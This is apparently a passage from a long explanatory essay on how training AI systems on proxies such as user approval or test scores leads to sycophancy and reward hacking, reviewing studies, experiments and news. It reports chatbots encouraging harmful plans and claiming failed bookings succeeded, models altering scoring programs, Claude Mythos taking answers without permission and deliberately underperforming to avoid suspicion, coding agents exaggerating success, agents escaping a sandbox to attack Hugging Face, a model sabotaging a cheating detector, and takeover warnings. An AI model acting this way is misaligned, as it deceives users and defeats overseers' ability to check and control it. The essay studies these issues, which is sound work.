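| Setting | What users liked | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to a chatbot therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Deciding whether to try something risky | Enjoying it afterwards | Leave out the drawbacks |
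| Discussing politics | Strong agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and suggested watching the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

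Most people who talk to a therapist would not reward advice like that, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users approve of it. The chatbot's notes described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the others properly. That makes the problem hard to find. If a chatbot harmed 2 users in 100, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

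The notes may seem to have made it too easy for the chatbot to identify susceptible users, so the researchers tried other versions in which half of the users approved of harmful advice. In one, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, both kinds opened the conversation identically, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of its conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others, so it often misjudged people who would have preferred good advice.

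Two obvious precautions only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, but those tests had often failed to detect the problem. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

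When the researchers let the trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. If it does, someone looking for openly bad intentions would rarely have found any.

The experiment doesn't show how often real chatbots behave like this. The users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and risky choices were enjoyable. Commercial developers also combine approval with other rewards, as OpenAI did. But the training method was simple, and similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues' argument requires only that a few real users sometimes reward bad advice, which is plausible.

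### Some flattery comes before the ratings

Human ratings can mislead a system in all the ways already described, and people often blame them for sycophancy. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that they are only part of the cause.

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then on preferences between answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage in three models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after imitation training was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it the same or lower in the other five.

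On a test of flattery in personal advice, for example, the model SmolLM3 scored 41 percent after learning to predict text, 77 percent after imitating examples and 74 percent after preference training. The largest rise after the imitation stage was in another model, OLMo 3, which went from echoing users' opinions 80 percent of the time to 94 percent. Most of that rise came in a further round of reinforcement learning after preference training.

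Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In one, HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In another, Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent, so people showed almost no preference for agreement. Some of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right.

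The collections differed most on unsound moral and personal claims. People comparing chatbots on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured validating answers to such claims by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries and took part in a project on differing values, people slightly favoured the less validating answers. Training on the first group's preferences would therefore produce a more flattering chatbot than training on the second group's.

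Giving a model information about the user also increases flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI noted that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

Yang and colleagues tested small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial developers may use different examples. Still, if a chatbot learned to flatter by imitating flattering answers, its flattery is not reward hacking, and correcting the reward might leave much of it in place. The GPT-4o update is different, since the model became noticeably worse after OpenAI changed what it rewarded.

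### What flattering answers do to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 chatbots with human advisers, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the writer of every post to be at fault, but the chatbots' replies supported the writer 51 percent of the time on average. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

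The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, about 1,600 people in total imagined themselves in quarrels where the Reddit community would have blamed them, and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In a third, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse people's actions about as often as leading products do, or to disapprove of them.

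People who talked to the supportive chatbot about a real quarrel rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In their letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

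The participants nevertheless preferred the supportive answers, rating them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were about 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Many called the flattering chatbot objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. A friendlier tone made no difference to that judgement either, so the harm came from the content of the answer.

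The experiments compared support with disapproval. No group received neutral advice or no advice, so the experiments don't show how people would have judged their quarrels if left alone. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real quarrels, and some people who became more confident may have been right. The participants all lived in the United States, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made peace.

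*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. The 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot first, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

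The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from that leaning. The choices of people with opposite leanings moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82 percent of the experts surveyed had predicted that they would move apart. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even its one-sided advice contained enough new information to outweigh the flattery. Much of this benefit disappeared with the extra-sycophantic chatbot, but it did not push people further towards their leaning than they would have gone alone.

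The two studies are compatible. Somebody choosing an investment can learn from a list of considerations, even a slanted one. In a quarrel, the most important missing information is often the other person's view, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention it. People also have more pride at stake when the question is whether they behaved badly.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Approval may therefore rise with flattery up to a point and then fall. If so, training a chatbot on approval would not produce extreme flattery, but it could still produce enough to make people less willing to apologise. The GPT-4o update fits this pattern, since users in the early trial liked it and many others soon complained.

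### How current chatbots score

Newer models still have the problem. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used chatbots in conversations of five user messages and five replies. A language model played the user and kept pressing, for example by asking again, mentioning its distress or citing its seniority at work. xAI's Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, giving way or flattering the user in 26.2 percent of conversations, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 64.4 percent. About a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all of them came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

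These percentages don't describe everyday use. The researchers wrote two scenarios for each slot in the test, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. This made the test harder and may also have made DeepSeek, one of the eight chatbots tested, look worse compared with the others.

They also scored the chatbots on how well they responded to what users said about their feelings and circumstances. A chatbot could fail by ignoring a user's distress, exaggerating it, or overriding the user's own decisions. The second score matters because a developer can reduce flattery by making a chatbot cold. The researchers tested the chatbots with standard instructions, with instructions to put accuracy first, and with instructions to be both accurate and warm. The table gives the failure rates for two of the models.

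| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: response to feelings | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: response to feelings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | at most 1.8% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

With the accuracy instructions, all eight chatbots flattered less but responded worse to users' feelings, although for three of them the decline could have been chance. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have counted this as a complete success. The mixed instructions did better overall, but they were tuned to this test and may work less well on other conversations.

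The FIGS results are also evidence that kindness differs from flattery. A chatbot can tell a frightened user that their fear makes sense but their plan is bad. Similarly, the INSIGHT nurses told mothers to calm the baby and then check whether it was hungry.

Most tests of sycophancy may not measure the versions of chatbots that the public uses. Researchers usually reach a model through an interface meant for programmers, whereas most people use a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same Reddit quarrels to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek both ways. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 7.6 times as high.

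The one striking exception came from a test in which the researchers gave each chatbot both sides of a quarrel in separate conversations, to see whether it would tell both people that they had done nothing wrong. DeepSeek did so for 82.3 percent of quarrels through the programmers' interface but only 43 percent on its website. The cause of these differences is unclear, because the companies don't publish everything they add to their consumer products. But the same model can evidently be much more or less sycophantic depending on how a company presents it.

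### Practice scores and exam scores

A pupil who is stuck on a maths problem will usually be pleased to get the answer. It is harder to tell whether the pupil has learned anything, and this may not become clear until the exam.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. A second group could also use an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third could use a version that gave hints without revealing the answer.

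| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no chatbot | Exam score compared with no chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

Practice scores had some value as a proxy, since they correctly ranked the guarded chatbot above the ordinary one. But they wrongly ranked the ordinary chatbot above no chatbot, which is the comparison a school would care about when deciding whether to allow it. They also made the guarded chatbot look like a huge improvement, when the exam showed no clear gain.

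The pupils misjudged how much the chatbots had helped them. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A company that trained its tutor on pupils' ratings could therefore have made it less helpful.

Bastani and colleagues did not train either chatbot to raise practice scores, so their experiment did not involve reward hacking. It also does not prove that giving hints protected the pupils, because teachers had supplied the guarded chatbot with correct solutions and common errors, while the ordinary one often got the problems wrong.

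Three randomised trials from 2026 found mixed results for AI tutors in normal teaching. The most favourable result came from Sierra Leone, where teachers led lessons using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with stronger pupils gaining the most. The overall increase is more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

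Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. They report in *One Click Away* that the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor. A tutor that declines to give answers may help pupils who persist with it, but it can't help those who ignore it.

The least favourable result comes from a US university, where *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

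The trials in Turkey and Sierra Leone are consistent with the explanation that AI tutors work when teachers supervise them and fail when students use them to avoid effort. But the trials also differed in the students' ages, the subjects, the tutors and what the students would otherwise have been doing, so they can't show whether that explanation is right. They do show that AI tutors don't always help or always harm. They also suggest that developers should judge a tutor by what students can do without it, since students' satisfaction and practice scores can both mislead.

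### A toy that answers "I'm sad"

Small children can't judge a chatbot's advice, and some can barely describe what is wrong, but companies sell soft toys that use a language model to hold conversations. In 2026, Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published a study of how young children play with one such toy, called Gabbo. When a child said "I'm sad", the toy told the child not to worry, called itself a happy little bot and suggested carrying on with the fun.

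An adult might have asked what had happened. The researchers were concerned that a reply like this could suggest to a child that sadness doesn't matter. Like the household system's sweet, the reply is an attempt to change an unhappy child's mood without finding out the cause.

The resemblance doesn't show that anyone trained Gabbo to keep children cheerful. The toy may have misheard the child, or its language model may have received the right words and responded badly. Its makers may also have instructed it to be upbeat, which would be a design choice and not something it learned from a reward. Other exchanges suggest poor understanding. The toy struggled with pretend play, and when a child said "I love you", it replied with a stiff reminder to follow the guidelines. A system that had learned to win children's affection would hardly have said that. Finding out what the toy was trained to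 maximise would require its training records, or at least an experiment that varied the reward.

The study was small and short, so it can't show whether such replies affect children's development. In its 2026 assessment of AI toys, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, advised parents not to give the toys to children aged five or under and to be extremely cautious with older children. More than a quarter of the replies in its tests were unsuitable for children, and its reviewers also objected to features that encourage children to become emotionally attached to the toys. This advice is based on how the toys behave, not on evidence that they have harmed children. It seems sensible as a precaution, since the toys' benefits for young children are also unproven.

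In *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey considered what might happen if parents left children with robots for much of the day. Young children become attached to people who respond to them sensitively, and a robot might imitate some of this by detecting a cry or a frown and producing a comforting response. But the Sharkeys argue that good care responds to the cause of an emotion and not merely to its display. A child may cry in much the same way over a lost toy as over being hurt by an adult. These call for very different responses, and even a robot that recognised crying perfectly could not choose between them from the crying alone.

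Joanna Bryson replied the same year in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*. As the title suggests, she disagreed mainly about how much harm to expect. Children already grow up with many kinds of imperfect care, and most cope. A robot that responds clumsily for part of the day is unlikely to outweigh everything else in a child's life.

Bryson's reply is persuasive about a toy like Gabbo, which a child might play with for half an hour before telling a parent about the sadness anyway, but less so about a machine that responds to every cry. Crying is how a small child gets an adult to come and find out what is wrong, and a machine that stops the crying first may keep the adult away. In the household example, the parent working in another room hears no crying and has no reason to check on the child.

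## Do more capable systems serve the intention or the measure?

The household system knows almost nothing about children. One could object that a cleverer system would realise the parent never meant sweets and would start dinner.

### The nanny and the dopamine drip

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls such stories incoherent. The argument goes roughly like this:

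1. The machine in the story is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. It concludes that the drip satisfies its instructions, and carries on when its programmers protest that they meant something else.
3. It could do this only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. Anything so intelligent would know that its conclusions can be wrong. Its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date, and it often has to cut its reasoning short.
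5. The machine would therefore contradict itself. It would notice this and redesign itself to take more of the context into account, including the protests.

The argument fails at step 3, because a system can ignore a protest without being sure it is right. Suppose the household system gains a language model and can correctly explain that the parent wants the child to eat dinner. Its training still gives the parent's wishes no weight and awards 29 points for a sweet, so the system becomes more likely to hand out sweets. Understanding the parent could make matters worse, since a system that can predict the parent's objections can learn to hand out sweets while the parent is out.

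Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Loosemore criticises, had made a similar point in 2011 when he wrote that people tend to imagine an AI as a ghost that receives its own code and can reinterpret the parts its programmers got wrong. Loosemore replies that programmers could add code that checks their intentions. Yudkowsky had considered this too but worried that a system told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore finds that odd, because a system that must ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. This is a good answer if asking first is a strict rule, but if the system is only rewarded for getting approval, then approval is another proxy. The flattering version of GPT-4o showed how a chatbot can earn approval without helping.

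*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015) accepts one argument from Loosemore's paper despite this reply. Programmers would test a machine on small requests, such as stacking blocks, turning off the lights or discussing a sonnet, long before letting it run the world. A machine that took "make people happy" to mean putting them on a dopamine drip would misread those requests too, and nobody would develop it further. Sotala therefore abandons the idea of a brilliant machine that takes everything literally.

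A system may still understand a value without holding it. Sotala describes meeting someone with strong psychopathic traits who had believed, until quite late in life, that people cried as a tactic to win sympathy. This person had nonetheless been popular and even charismatic. A machine might likewise give all the right answers while people can still correct it, and behave differently once they can't. Sotala defends only a weak version of the worry, that human values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts, and expects that cautious researchers could probably solve the problem.

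Loosemore also predicted that machines would be safe if they balanced many weak constraints at once, as brains and neural networks do. Such machines would be flexible and sensitive to context, whereas logic-based systems might be rigid. Today's language models are neural networks, and they understand most instructions in context. Researchers can test whether they also act on that understanding.

### A car that waits on the ramp

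The first systematic test used much simpler systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulations and trained agents of different sizes on them. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as agents grew? | Was there a sudden change? |
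| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
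| River Raid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Ignores the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In the third case, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Stopping earns more reward because it raises the average speed. In a made-up example with 20 cars, all of them travel at 50 km/h if the car merges. If it waits, the other 19 travel at 60 km/h and the average speed, including the stationary car, is 57 km/h. On a 10-kilometre road, merging gives everyone a 12-minute journey, while waiting cuts the journey to 10 minutes for 19 drivers. But once the waiting driver has been stuck for more than 50 minutes, the average journey is longer than if the car had merged.

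The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. Someone who tested only the smaller agents would have seen the proxy and the true reward agree, with no sign that a somewhat larger agent would behave differently.

Pan and colleagues also varied other abilities. Finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulation, more accurate infection data slightly lowered the true reward. In River Raid, larger networks did not lower the true reward with either proxy, but with one of them, longer training raised both the proxy and the true reward at first and then lowered the true reward.

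The second River Raid proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Greater ability therefore helps when the proxy and the goal require the same skills. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

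None of these agents had any concept of what a commuter or a government might want, so experiments on them can't settle the argument with Loosemore, who describes a machine that does understand its programmers.

### Cheating with the instructions in view

Some language models cheat on tasks even though they can describe what their users want. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives models programming and research tasks that a program scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 sometimes found the answer the scoring program would check its work against, or changed that program so that any answer would pass.

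On METR's general software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent, and on one of them o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more often on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. Human programmers who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

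After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". In a third kind of case, it searched for answers that it wrongly assumed were available. Only the first case clearly contradicts the hope that a model will follow the user's intention if it understands it. Even there, METR asked only afterwards, so the answers show that o3 could recognise the problem, but not that recognising it played any part in the decision.

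METR then changed the instructions on one research task and ran the model 20 times with each version. Rogero (2026) reprints the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
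| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, chance could explain most of the differences. But asking the models not to cheat did not solve the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only need to know what people mean.

Later models have gone further. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the report on tests that the developer published with the model. Claude Mythos gained access to a task's correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model evidently expected people to object. In other cases, it is less clear whether the model expected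 this. Rogero cites a test by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

### Do better models cheat more often?

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies cheating under controlled conditions by placing language models in small grid worlds that researchers built in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning. In some of these worlds, the agent receives one reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. For example, an agent in the tomato world can make all the tomatoes look watered without watering them, much as the household system could put a cushion over its microphone. The figures below are averages over 100 attempts.

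| World | Model | Reward received | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret these results as reward hacking, but that interpretation fits the tomato world best. In the supervisor world, the models took a hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they weren't taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini went back and forth between two squares, rather like the boat in CoastRunners, but this earned it much less reward than Qwen got by going round the track, so it looks more like poor play than a successful exploit.

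The models also had no description of the task. A one-sentence instruction to complete laps raised another Qwen model's hidden score in the boat race from −9 to 22. That is a large improvement, though Çağatan and Zhao point out that it is still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without the hint.

High hidden scores could also be misleading. In a world that tests whether an agent lets people switch it off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, where the maximum is about 40. Its reasoning showed that it walked into the off switch because it had mistaken it for an object to collect.

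The researchers then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score stayed the same or fell. The larger models did no better. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early and then stopped exploring. Training couldn't correct this directly because it didn't use the hidden score.

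Comparisons of commercial models give conflicting results on whether greater capability makes models cheat more often. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. A third study found the opposite. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models from 2024 and 2025 and found that o3 cheated by far the most, but Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. How a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is.

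The most recent figures support this. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan tested current models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated least, in 0.8 percent of cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and several others in 10 percent or more.

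Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that met 100 independent opportunities to cheat each day would cheat at least once on about 55 percent of days. The rate depends heavily on the test. In early 2026 METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one set of difficult programming tasks, and Thaman found that models which behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

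This behaviour also occurs outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined records of people using coding agents for real work and found that the agents often exaggerated their success or weakened checks on what they had done. Rogero reports that nearly 2 percent of the records contained severe cases of this.

Ability more clearly affects the methods a system uses. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to their tests. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to the Fakti.bg article *Paul Christiano*. A weaker model with the same tendency would have failed the test without getting out of the environment.

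### From cheating to sabotage

Someone who cheats at cards may be perfectly honest at work. Developers often train models on faulty tasks without knowing it, so it matters whether a model that learns to exploit those tasks will still behave as intended on others.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. But Rogero reports that it also became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool 12 percent of the time.

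One possible explanation, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that a model that learns enough shortcuts also learns, more generally, to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Another is that the model learns what sort of character it is. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice and praise Hitler, although the training had covered neither subject.

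Ordinary training on human feedback removed the Anthropic model's bad behaviour from casual conversation, but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to sabotage and deceit, presumably because the model was now following instructions rather than defying them. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the technique works, and that its inventors recommend using it alongside other precautions. Preventing the cheating also stopped the spread, but to do that developers must first find the faults in their tasks.

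A later Anthropic study found a narrower effect. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find and called the result Hacker Opus. It cheated on many kinds of tests but, like the normal version, still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do what it otherwise refused only when they told it that they would grade its response and made the grader visible.

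The two studies used different models and training, so it isn't clear why the cheating spread further in the first. The second study is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but much less so about agents that mostly work on tasks that end in some kind of test.

### Does a system want its reward?

Hacker Opus behaved as though the grade itself mattered to it. The influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not always have this result, though people often assume it does because training pushes a system to raise its reward.

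Turner's point applies most directly to learning rules like the household system's, in which points strengthen whatever the system was doing when they arrived. After some weeks it gives sweets when it detects crying, but learning to do this doesn't require it to have any concept of points. If the parent unplugged the counter and stopped the training, it would keep giving sweets.

The essay describes an imaginary robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot later worked out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but it would have little reason to, because its training has strengthened habits concerned with rubbish. A robot that cared about clearing rubbish would also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin.

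One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce systems that pursue reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours robots that seek reward, the goal or red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people care about many other things.

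The argument doesn't cover every kind of system. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, mentions an objection by the writer Gwern that a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward. A system that predicts how many points each possible action will earn and picks the highest is an obvious candidate. A household system of this kind would put the cushion over the microphone as soon as it worked out the result, without having tried it. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to methods that learn without such predictions.

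Turner also acknowledged not having analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model, which has turned out to be the important case. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests, so it can reason about them from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to high scores.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test of whether a model follows its developers' preferences or its grader's. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy a programming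 task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, against the wishes of OpenAI's leadership in both conditions. Whether it was honest depended on whether honesty was rewarded. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please either users, developers or graders, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

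These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the public model may have behaved better. The measured effect also applies only to the tasks in the test. A model might follow the grader's preferences because it wants reward for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself, and the method doesn't distinguish between these.

Some evidence also comes from finished commercial models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

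Turner was therefore right that a reward function is not automatically a system's goal, but training can still produce something close to a reward seeker. The difference affects how a parent should test the household system. If the system has only learned a habit of giving sweets, the parent can discover the habit by watching. If it pursues points, watching may not reveal this, because the system may serve dinner every evening until it finds another way to score, such as a cushion, or concludes that nobody is counting points any more.

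### A warning and some doubts

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of learning rewards from human comparisons, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) present the argument that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles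 and did not aim to take complete control.

Christiano stresses that any probability here is a personal judgement. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hopes the actual chance is much lower because they won't do that. In September he had estimated a 4 percent chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

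There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. Models do cheat to raise their scores, some can recognise that people would object, and o3's tendency to follow the grader increased during training. The claim that this would lead models to take control of the world is much more speculative. A model optimising for a high score on a programming test usually has easier ways to get one, and it lacks the broader goals that would be a large part of a takeover.

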